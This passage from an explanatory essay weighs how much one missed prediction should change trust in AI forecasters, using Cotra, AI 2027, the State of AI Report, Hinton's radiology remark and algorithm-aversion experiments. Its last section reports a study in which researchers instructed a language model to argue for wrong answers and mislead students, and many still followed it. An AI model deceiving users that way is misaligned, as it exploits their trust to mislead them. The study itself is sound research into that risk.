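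Todd's FrontierMath forecast is a real example of this. Most members of the institute's panel had expected even less progress, so Todd missed by less than most of them did. The AI Digest participants had answered months earlier and gave a median of 40% for the end of 2025. The best score on a test doesn't fall, so anyone who expected 40% by then must have expected at least that much by the end of 2026, when Todd expected 32%. Todd therefore seems to have expected slower progress than they did. The two groups may have started from different figures, since the survey quoted OpenAI's 24% for o3 and Epoch AI's own tests gave that model 18.7% at most, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The miss is a small reason to follow Todd rather than the typical panel member, but it counts against Todd for someone who already reads people like the survey's participants.

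### Finding a usable class

A class is only useful if people joined it before the outcome was known. Superforecasters meet this condition. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel either finished in the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament or did very well on Good Judgment Open. Most qualified through the IARPA tournament, years before the AI results that now count against them. Forecasters can also be grouped by their AI timelines if somebody recorded these at the time, as the AI Digest survey did. Grouping them by remembered timelines works badly because people revise their timelines after big news. A class such as "people who took AI progress seriously" is not useful, because it is too easy to decide afterwards who belonged to it.

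The selection of predictions can also bias a hit rate. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete is on the Ledger's list of misses, and it is famous largely because it failed. If failed predictions get more attention than successful ones, a list of the most prominent ones will have a lower hit rate than the same people's full records. The Ledger's success rate of one in five is therefore a poor starting estimate for a company leader's next forecast.

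The class also needs enough members. With *k* at 27 and five results each, one member's average has a variance 6.4 times the variance in skill. It takes about 26 members to reduce the standard error of the class average to half the standard deviation of skill, and about 100 to reduce it to a quarter. Ten company leaders with five resolved forecasts each would leave a standard error of 0.8 standard deviations, too large to tell much about leaders as a class from their average. These figures assume that members err independently. The tournament had 169 participants, but its comparison on AI rests on four related outcomes.

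Finally, the classes must differ, and many plausible ones don't. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports the panel's first results, which showed no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Superforecasters and experts also mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, experts expected more progress. Similar forecasts will get similar scores, so sorting forecasters by profession is of little use. In contrast, a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median tournament participant, equivalent to the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

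On this evidence, the best default is to compare someone who forecasts AI seriously with one broad group of experts and skilled generalists, giving at most a small bonus for expertise in AI. If good data on subgroups become available, a model with nested groups can use them while keeping the broad average.

### From one-year tests to distant questions

The AI Digest participants' forecasts of 2025 test scores were about right on average, and their median date for human-level machines was 2030. AI Futures Project says this would "naively" suggest that such machines are on track for 2030. The inference is naive because participants with later dates forecast the test scores just as well. By Bayes' rule, a year of test results changes how much to trust a 2030 view relative to a 2050 view only if those results were more likely under one view than the other.

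Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. A crucial disagreement between them is over how closely test scores track progress towards human-level AI. Two people who disagree about that can still make identical forecasts for next year's test scores, and if they do, the results won't show which of them is right. Forecasts of revenue or of AI's usefulness at work might be more informative, because they bear on that disagreement.

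In 2020 the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* listed as an open question whether calibration on forecasts of up to five years is associated with calibration on longer ones. The tournament's organisers hoped to address the same issue by asking whether accurate short-term forecasters held distinctive views about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of each risk by 2100. Luck in the accuracy scores can't fully explain this. Among participants who answered all 38 questions, the measured correlation should be about three-quarters of the real one, assuming independent results and a *k* of 27.

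This finding means that the most and least accurate participants held much the same range of views about the future, so an observer can't use their accuracy to decide which view to trust. It doesn't show that skill fails to carry over to long-term questions, because nobody yet knows which of those forecasts were right.

Older forecasts on other subjects have had time to resolve. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgments that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on topics where specialists had no short-term advantage. So a short-term advantage for specialists in a subject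 is a mildly hopeful sign for longer forecasts on it. AI experts had such an advantage in the tournament, though on only four related questions.

Generalists may still be better than specialists at judging uncertainty. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a survey by Rhys in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but superforecasters were better at giving ranges likely to contain the result. For an AI question that resolves years from now, an observer might therefore reasonably use specialists' central estimate and widen the range if superforecasters' ranges are wider.

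Forecasters also become less accurate at longer horizons, whether or not their ranking changes. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at 11 years or more. If a comparison group has a good hit rate on next year's tests, its expected hit rate for the 2040s should start much lower.

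A forecaster's own short-term record can contribute only a little. If the errors on the survey's five tests have a correlation of 0.3, the five count as 2.3 independent results and get a weight of 8% in judging the next short-term forecast. Tetlock reported a correlation of about 0.5 between short-term and long-term calibration, which halves the weight to 4% for a long-term forecast. A very good or very bad year on AI tests should therefore hardly affect trust in the same person's predicted date for AGI.

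The choice of class, by contrast, can greatly change the answer to a distant question. In another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk tried to find out why. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of about 10%. Applying the tournament's 2.8 to 1 in full would raise that to 15%, and taking the square root of the ratio, to allow for the distance between the questions, gives 13%. Both adjustments treat the experts in the two projects as interchangeable. Even then, the estimate depends mostly on the starting weights, and short-term accuracy offers little guidance on how to set them.

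Better evidence should come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. Otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, which should barely change an observer's relative trust in the two groups.

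## Four public records of AI forecasts

Until the questions about 2030 and later resolve, observers have to judge AI forecasters by their short-term predictions, which the forecasters have mostly graded themselves. The wording of a prediction and the rule used to grade it often affect a forecaster's record more than any single result does.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would report by the end of the year. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The record at the time of the forecast was 4 hours 49 minutes. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of 15 hours. The 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately,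 but "probably around 40 hours".

By early March Cotra thought the median was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's range for December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra relied more on the fact that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 METR tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

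In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR found that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly 40 hours, Cotra's 80th percentile. The forecast runs until 31 December, when the trend would reach about 50 hours.

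Cotra gave a 20% chance that METR's figure would end above 40 hours. If it does, an 80% claim will have failed, which favours overconfidence over calibration by 1.5 to 1 under the assumptions used earlier. An observer who was 80% sure that Cotra was calibrated should then be 73% sure.

The statistics behind a time horizon are open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with more flexible statistical models, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. Cotra's wording avoids an argument over whose estimate is right by referring to the figure METR reports, and it accepts in advance that METR will have to add new tasks. One weakness is that Cotra had joined METR by March, so Cotra's employer now produces the number that decides the forecast.

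### Calibrated and still too slow

Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, and graded them on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026*, another Planned Obsolescence post.

| Subject | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not achieved |
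| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not achieved |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably achieved | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | Write a publishable research paper from scratch | Ambiguous |

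Perfect calibration implies four successes in the first group and one in the second by 31 December. In August the counts were about three and one, yet Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

Both can be true because a change of pace has little effect on a handful of yes-or-no results. Suppose each task has a constant monthly chance of being achieved, and that progress 40% faster than expected raises that chance by 40%. The expected number of successes by December rises only from 5 to 5.8, while luck gives the total a standard deviation of about 1.3. The August count is also roughly what the original forecasts implied for that date, which was 3.1 successes in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

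Cotra estimated the pace from how early and how decisively AI passed some of the thresholds. AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics and video. The time horizon gives a similar figure. Growth from 4.8 to 24 hours by the end of December requires a doubling every five months, and a doubling every 3.6 months is about 40% faster. With exponential growth, a moderate error in the rate becomes a large error in the level within a year.

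The mathematics paper is the hardest task to grade. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra at first announced that the prediction had failed. Several people replied that the systems couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra now calls the case ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

Whether the paper counts makes a real difference in a set of five forecasts. Cotra could be calibrated, or she could be overconfident, with events she gives a 20% chance happening 35% of the time. Assuming none of the other four tasks is accomplished by December, the result favours calibration by 1.3 to 1 if the paper counts and by 2.8 to 1 if it doesn't.

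Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI models, which disagreed about the birthday party. The wording of one task also changed between the two posts. In January the task was to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, but in August it was to match a top player with 50 hours of practice. No AI had met either standard, so the change didn't affect the grade, but rewording a prediction before grading it can accidentally turn a miss into a hit.

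### Cotra's earlier record

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue. Cotra expected revenue at the three largest AI companies to reach $17 billion, but the 2025 survey's organisers put the outcome at about $30.5 billion. Cotra wrote of having "completely bombed" the question, though the forecast was slightly closer than the survey's median forecast of $16 billion.

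High placings in that survey also deserve less weight than they seem to. Third place among the 413 people ranked is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average result, but the survey had few questions and their errors were related, so with a *k* of 27 the result gets a weight of only about 8%. The best estimate of a third-placed participant's skill is therefore around the 75th percentile. One further result would move that estimate about a thirtieth of the way towards the new result. Todd found that almost everyone expected AI to progress too slowly over this period, so Cotra's score on the time horizon is probably close to what peers would have scored.

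Cotra also forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. This forecast has attracted less notice. In mid-August the AI Futures Project was using 161 as the current level. Steady growth toward 169 would have put the score at about 163 by then, so on this broader measure the forecast was close and perhaps slightly too high. Anyone who judges Cotra's forecasting by the time horizon should also consider the index.

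Cotra was cautious about applying the short-term results to larger questions. In the January post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research during 2026, and several other forecasters said this seemed high. In March Cotra thought 10% was about right again. In the August post, Cotra chose not to raise such probabilities automatically, partly because the tasks Cotra had chosen were easy to specify and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

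### What *AI 2027* predicted

The forecast in *AI 2027* is harder to identify. The scenario gives one date for each event and usually no probability. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster whose median is later than 2027 gives AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year, so its failure to arrive by then would not be a miss under the definition used here.

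Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people something specific to test. A reader who treats every detail as a confident prediction will find many misses that the writers expected.

The AI Futures Project dealt with this by measuring pace instead of counting hits. At a pace of 50%, events that take one year in the scenario take two in reality. The measured pace depends on several choices.

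| Basis for the comparison | Pace relative to *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| 2025 predictions, averaged by category | 58% to 66% |
| 2025 predictions, mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
| 2025 predictions, median of the individual predictions | 84% |
| Coding time horizon, against the published graph | 66% |
| Coding time horizon, against the model | 104% |

The two time-horizon figures differ because the group drew the graph incorrectly. The graph showed the length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time rising faster than the group's April 2025 model implied. Actual progress was slightly ahead of the model's path and well behind the graph's.

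The fair grade for the published forecast is 66%, because readers in April 2025 saw the graph, and the ability to check one's own graphs is part of a forecaster's reliability. The 104% figure is the right one for judging whether the model's assumptions were sound. Both are grades of the same forecast, so counting them as separate results would be wrong.

The group's headline figure of 65% is less favourable than the alternatives. The group averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate, but averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given a better grade. Self-grading doesn't always favour the forecaster, but the choice of average alone changed the result by about 20 percentage points.

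Outside graders have the same freedom. The scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits the same model with 80% in August, adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% in late September, and calls the forecast "remarkably close". How close a score seems also depends on the starting point, since 74.5% is most of the way from zero to 85% but only a fifth of the way from 72%.

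In one case the grade fell because the group changed its view of the past. The scenario included estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research ("uplift"). After publication, a METR trial found that programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the group lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. It now thinks uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) suggests that the grade is arguably too harsh. The group was wrong about the level of uplift when it wrote, but that error is weak evidence of how well it predicted its growth.

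### How much the scenario's record weighs

Earlier, the 15 first-year predictions counted as about ten independent ones, on the assumption that only those about computing power were related. Ten is probably too high, because all 15 depend to some degree on the general pace of AI. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 15 count as 1.9 independent predictions. With a *k* of 27, the first year then gets a weight of about 6% in judging the group's skill, compared with 27% if it counts as ten. The 65% figure was a good reason to push back the scenario's dates, but only a small reason to think less of the people who wrote it.

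Later gradings support that restraint. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in August. They found the scenario's early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, very accurate, and its mid-2026 section much less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies had not reached the security level the scenario described. The largest error was on a poll of how important the public considers AI. They wonder whether they picked the wrong poll, because AI seems to them far more prominent than it was a year earlier.

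The August grading also left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. That is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but anyone judging the forecasters should still count the SWE-bench miss. Otherwise, early failures drop out of a forecaster's record just because time has passed.

By November the group thought it had been too cautious. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. This had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their August model.

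Taken at face value, that is a failed claim made with 96% confidence. A calibrated forecaster would miss 4% of such claims. If an overconfident one would miss 30%, the miss favors overconfidence by 7.5 to 1, and an 80% belief that the group is calibrated falls to 35%. But nobody has measured the speed-up directly, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If one in four such estimates falls on the wrong side of the 1.7 threshold, the ratio drops to about 1.5 to 1, and the belief falls only to 73%.

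Other evidence from the same month points the opposite way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those the two companies see in real work. The AI Futures Project grades its time-horizon forecast against METR's tests, so Naam's figures don't make the forecast a miss. But they suggest that a forecaster could predict the test results perfectly and still mislead readers about what AI can do at work.

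An observer who lowered their trust in the group in early 2026 for overestimating the pace of progress would have had to lower it again in November for underestimating it. Small adjustments after each grading would have kept the observer's opinion much closer to a sensible one throughout.

### The State of AI Report's seventieth result

One more result changes the hit rate of a longer record much less. The State of AI Report has 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The table shows its hit rate under three ways of counting partials, and how much one more result would change each rate.

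| Treatment of partials | Hit rate now | After a miss | After a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 47.8% | 47.1% | 48.6% |
| Count as half a hit | 57.2% | 56.4% | 57.9% |
| Count as hits | 66.7% | 65.7% | 67.1% |

A seventieth result moves the rate by at most one percentage point, whereas a forecaster with four hits out of four drops 20 points after one miss. Pooling reduces the effect further. If the *k* of 27 also applies to hit rates, the report's own record has a weight of 72%, and the next result moves the estimate by 1/97 of the difference between the two. Counting partials differently has a far larger effect, moving the rate by up to 19 points.

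Only 8 of the first 59 predictions were graded as partials, but 5 of the 10 graded in 2026 were. At the earlier rate, the chance of five or more partials in ten would be less than 1% in any one year, and the chance of that happening at least once in eight years would be about 5%. The predictions may have become more detailed, giving each one more ways to fail, or the grading may have become more lenient. The report advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". It publishes a justification with every verdict and never edits a prediction's original wording, so outside readers can regrade the five, which is the best protection against lenient self-grading.

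That batch also included only two full hits. At the earlier hit rate of 53%, a result that poor would have about a 4% chance of occurring in any one year but roughly a one in four chance of occurring at least once in eight years, so it is a weak sign of decline.

In an analysis of the first seven years, the report scored 75% on industry predictions and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, with half credit for partly correct predictions. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each. If a forecaster's skill varies between subjects about as much as skill varies between tournament participants, four results get a weight of 13%. The estimate for the next geopolitical prediction is then about 56%, just below the overall average of 59%.

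None of these hit rates measures calibration, because the predictions were made without probabilities. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as a particular company passing a particular revenue figure within a year. That is fair, but a reader can't tell whether 48% is impressive unless a rival forecaster assigned probabilities to the same statements before their outcomes were known.

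The nine open predictions for 2027 differ greatly in how easy they are to grade. One on the State of AI Report (2026) scorecard is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. Another is simply "AGI 2027", which people could reasonably grade in opposite ways if they disagree about what AGI means. A miss on it would lower the hit rate by less than a percentage point but would probably attract more attention than the other eight results combined.

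### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

The best-known miss in AI forecasting was a prediction with no probability and no agreed terms. At a conference in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. According to a long transcript in MRIquestions' *Is the Singularity Near?*, he went on to say it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years", and said there were plenty of radiologists already.

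Many later accounts leave out Hinton's ten-year deadline. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, gives only the five-year figure. The forecast failed in 2021 under the five-year deadline and came due in late 2026 under the ten-year one. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present, recalls that nobody on stage objected, and he separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training radiologists.

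Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists turned out badly. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology expected the national supply to grow by 26% over 30 years. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that radiologists are still in demand. The article's headline figure, a shortage of 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area, doesn't test Hinton's remark, because it refers to the technologists who operate the scanners and he was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

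Such predictions may also have affected the supply of doctors. *Premature Autopsy*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, reports that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020 because students thought the career too risky. Demand for radiologists then surged. If a forecast that a profession will disappear discourages people from entering it, the resulting shortage helps make the forecast wrong.

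The claim about the technology is harder to grade. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that American regulators had approved more than 1,000 medical AI applications, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most detect one kind of abnormality, while radiologists also advise other doctors. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) notes that some systems now draft preliminary interpretations. AI clearly did not outperform radiologists at the whole job by Hinton's five-year deadline. Whether it beats them at reading images after ten years depends on which images and which radiologists are used in the comparison.

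AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Hinton was grading his own forecast and clarified it after the outcome, so the clarification deserves less credit than a narrow claim in 2016 would have. The clarification is still plausible, because the transcript compares deep learning with radiologists mainly on the experience each can gain.

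### What an unquantified remark can show

Hinton's words "completely obvious" suggest high confidence, but he never gave a number, and a miss at 99% should reduce trust far more than one at 80%. An observer who can't tell which he meant should average the chance of a miss over the plausible readings. If 80%, 90% and 99% are equally likely, a calibrated speaker would miss about 10% of the time and an overconfident one 30%. An observer who was 80% sure that Hinton was calibrated should then be about 58% sure after the miss, nearly the same as if he had stated 90%.

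Some people draw much larger conclusions. *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attacked Hinton's estimate of a roughly 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity, citing the radiology forecast as proof of how wrong Hinton can be. But in the same interview, Huang said AI can analyse medical images better than people can, which is close to what Hinton says he meant.

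The miss gives Huang little support on extinction. With a *k* of 27, one result has a weight of under 4% in judging the next forecast of the same kind, and about half that for a distant question on another subject. It also isn't clear whether to raise or lower Hinton's 10%, because we can't tell from one remark what kind of error he makes. If he is overconfident in the sense used here, his probabilities are too far from 50%, and correcting them would raise the 10%. If he expects AI to change the world too quickly, the correction would lower it.

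Huang also objects that no peer-reviewed work or sound mathematical model supports the figure. This objection doesn't rely on the radiology miss, and Hinton largely concedes it. He called 10% a not unreasonable guess but said nobody knows how to produce a proper estimate.

### Wrong timing and wrong direction

A forecast has a timing error if a different date would have made it correct. One way to compare timing errors is to divide the time the event took by the time the forecaster allowed.

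| Forecast | Time taken relative to forecast |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2026 milestones, by Cotra's estimate | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| *AI 2027*, graded in early 2026 | 1.5 |
| *AI 2027*, graded in August 2026 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| AI company leaders' six-month predictions, by Todd's rule of thumb | 1 to 3 |
| Hinton on radiologists, by Hinton's later estimate | about 3 |

The last figure comes from Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, which reports that Hinton admitted underestimating the time by a factor of about three. Tripling his five years gives 2031. The new date matters because a forecaster who says only that an event will come later than expected can never be wrong.

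When the factor is fairly stable, a reader can correct for it. If events usually take twice as long as company leaders predict, their next six-month prediction is a usable forecast for about a year from now. But one late event is a poor basis for such a correction, and the factor for *AI 2027* changed within months.

A forecast that gets the direction wrong would still be wrong with a different date. The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, and it calls this its worst recent miss. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model missed its deadline but came true soon afterwards. Each counts as one miss, although a reader would have learned something useful about AI from the second prediction and been misled by the first. The report also describes a third kind of error, choosing the right trend but the wrong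 company, as it did in a prediction about Apple.

Late forecasts should still count as misses. Predictions that AI will improve at something usually come true eventually, so a forecaster deserves little credit for getting the direction right unless well-informed rivals expected the opposite. Some forecasts are also useful only if their timing is right. A doctor writing in The New Republic knew several people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. For a student who turned down radiology in 2016, it makes little difference whether the forecast was ten years early or wrong.

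## Experiments on how people react to a wrong forecast

Psychologists and economists have measured how much a miss changes people's trust in a forecaster, mostly in experiments where the experimenters know how much it should change. People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and many who form a reasonable opinion of two forecasters still choose the worse one.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

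In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five experiments on people's reluctance to use a statistical model that forecasts better than they do. In the largest, 1,036 people recruited online predicted how American states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers, using the same facts about each state as the model. During ten practice rounds, some people saw how the model did, some saw how they did themselves, and some saw both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecast or their own for one more state. A perfect forecast paid $1, and each rank of error reduced the bonus by 15 cents.

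On average, the model was off by about four ranks and people by about eight. The model's forecasts would have earned an average of 49 cents, and people's own forecasts 30 cents. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives how many people chose each option.

| Results seen in practice | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 261 | 60% |
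| The model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model's results lowered the share of people who chose it from 57% to 43%. Given the size of the groups, the true drop is probably between 8 and 21 percentage points. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, had no clear effect on people's choices.

In other experiments in the series, the task was to predict how well business students had done. In one of them, 354 people chose between the model and another participant, rather than between the model and themselves, and seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Pride in one's own forecasts therefore can't be the whole explanation. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and the human's saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in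 one of the smaller experiments that difference could have been chance.

The effect held up when other researchers repeated the airline task with 438 people. Without practice, 67% chose the model, compared with 47% after seeing both sets of results. The original figures were 54% and 42%.

### Reasonable beliefs and costly choices

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how often they expected each forecaster to be right, so we can check whether opinions fell too far. "Right" meant within 5 percentiles of a student's true standing for the business students, and the exact rank for airline passengers. The table compares people who had seen no results with people who had seen only that forecaster's results.

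| Task and forecaster | Expected, no results seen | Expected, results seen | Actual | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model | 47% | 28% | 18% | 64% |
| Students, oneself | 37% | 27% | 14% | 42% |
| Students (repeat), model | 53% | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| Students (repeat), another person | 45% | 37% | 14% | 27% |
| Airlines, model | 61% | 30% | 12% | 62% |
| Airlines, oneself | 33% | 17% | 4% | 57% |

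In every case, people's expectations of the model's accuracy fell but remained too high. People who had watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts still thought it was right about twice as often as it was. They had greatly overestimated it at the start, so a large loss of confidence was justified.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in a model than in a person who makes the same mistake. The results of the student task are consistent with this, since people closed more of the gap for the model than for a human. In the airline task, they closed nearly the same fraction of the gap for both.

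Under the credibility formula, closing 64% of the gap after 15 results implies a *k* of about 8, and closing 42% implies about 21. Tournament data gave values between 10 and 27. A *k* of 8 is below that range but not obviously too low, because someone new to a model knows much less about its likely accuracy than a tournament organiser knows about a typical forecaster's.

The serious mistake came when people acted on their beliefs. In the first student experiment, those who saw both sets of results expected the model to be right 37% of the time and themselves 32%. The true figures were 18% and 14%, so they overestimated both but had the gap about right. But most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially after seeing the model perform. An observer who drops an AI forecaster after a miss can make the same mistake by not checking how the replacement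 did on the same question.

### When a machine's errors count for more

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. This seems to conflict with Dietvorst's results, but much of the difference comes from whether people have seen the algorithm fail. In an experiment in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, people did not generally prefer human advice, but after receiving bad advice they cut their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) also found no difference between unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared once people knew the advisers and had seen them err, and it disappeared when the adviser showed that it could learn.

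That last reaction makes sense if the learning is real, because old mistakes are then a worse guide to future ones. Todd's account of correcting two forecasting habits is a demonstration of this kind, though only later results can confirm it.

People's reactions to a mistake also depend on whether a person or an algorithm normally does the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college that tested its admissions process. In the test, either an admissions officer or an algorithm had to pick out 30 former students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. The researchers also varied whether the college normally used people or algorithms. Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about it, each from 1 to 6.

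| Usual method at the college | Officer's errors | Algorithm's errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.23 | 5.01 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.60 | 4.91 | 0.31 |

More than half of the extra harshness towards the algorithm disappeared when algorithms were the normal choice. If people judge human forecasters in the same way, a newcomer with an unusual method will lose more trust over a miss than an established institution would for the same miss. The test results alone don't justify that difference, although an institution with a long record should lose less trust.

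Reviews of the wider literature find that people dislike AI modestly on average, though this varies with the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a review of 163 studies meant to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings. The review tested whether people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't feel they need personal treatment. Most forecasting questions don't call for personal treatment, so whether people favour an AI forecaster may depend mainly on how capable they think it is, and a visible miss can change that opinion quickly.

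### Advisers who are always wrong

People can also react far too little. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. They instructed the model to argue for the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while in another, 128 students did not. The table shows how many switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

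| Model's record on the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

The model still persuaded 61% of students on the fifth question, even though they had just seen it get the previous four wrong. The students felt unsure about that question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

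Whether that is an underreaction depends on what the students thought possible. Suppose a student sees a 95% chance that the adviser is honest and right nine times in ten, and a 5% chance that it is misleading and right one time in ten. Each error makes the odds that it is misleading nine times higher. After four errors, the chance that it is honest is about 0.3%, and the student should treat its advice as evidence for the opposite answer. A student who never considers deception might start with an expected accuracy of 80% and hold that estimate as firmly as if it came from ten earlier results. Four errors would lower it to 57%, little better than a coin toss.

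The students did not clearly distinguish honest error from deliberate deception. After four wrong answers, they rated honest error as a cause at 5.7 out of 7 and deliberate deception at 5.9. The researchers had told the model to mislead the students.

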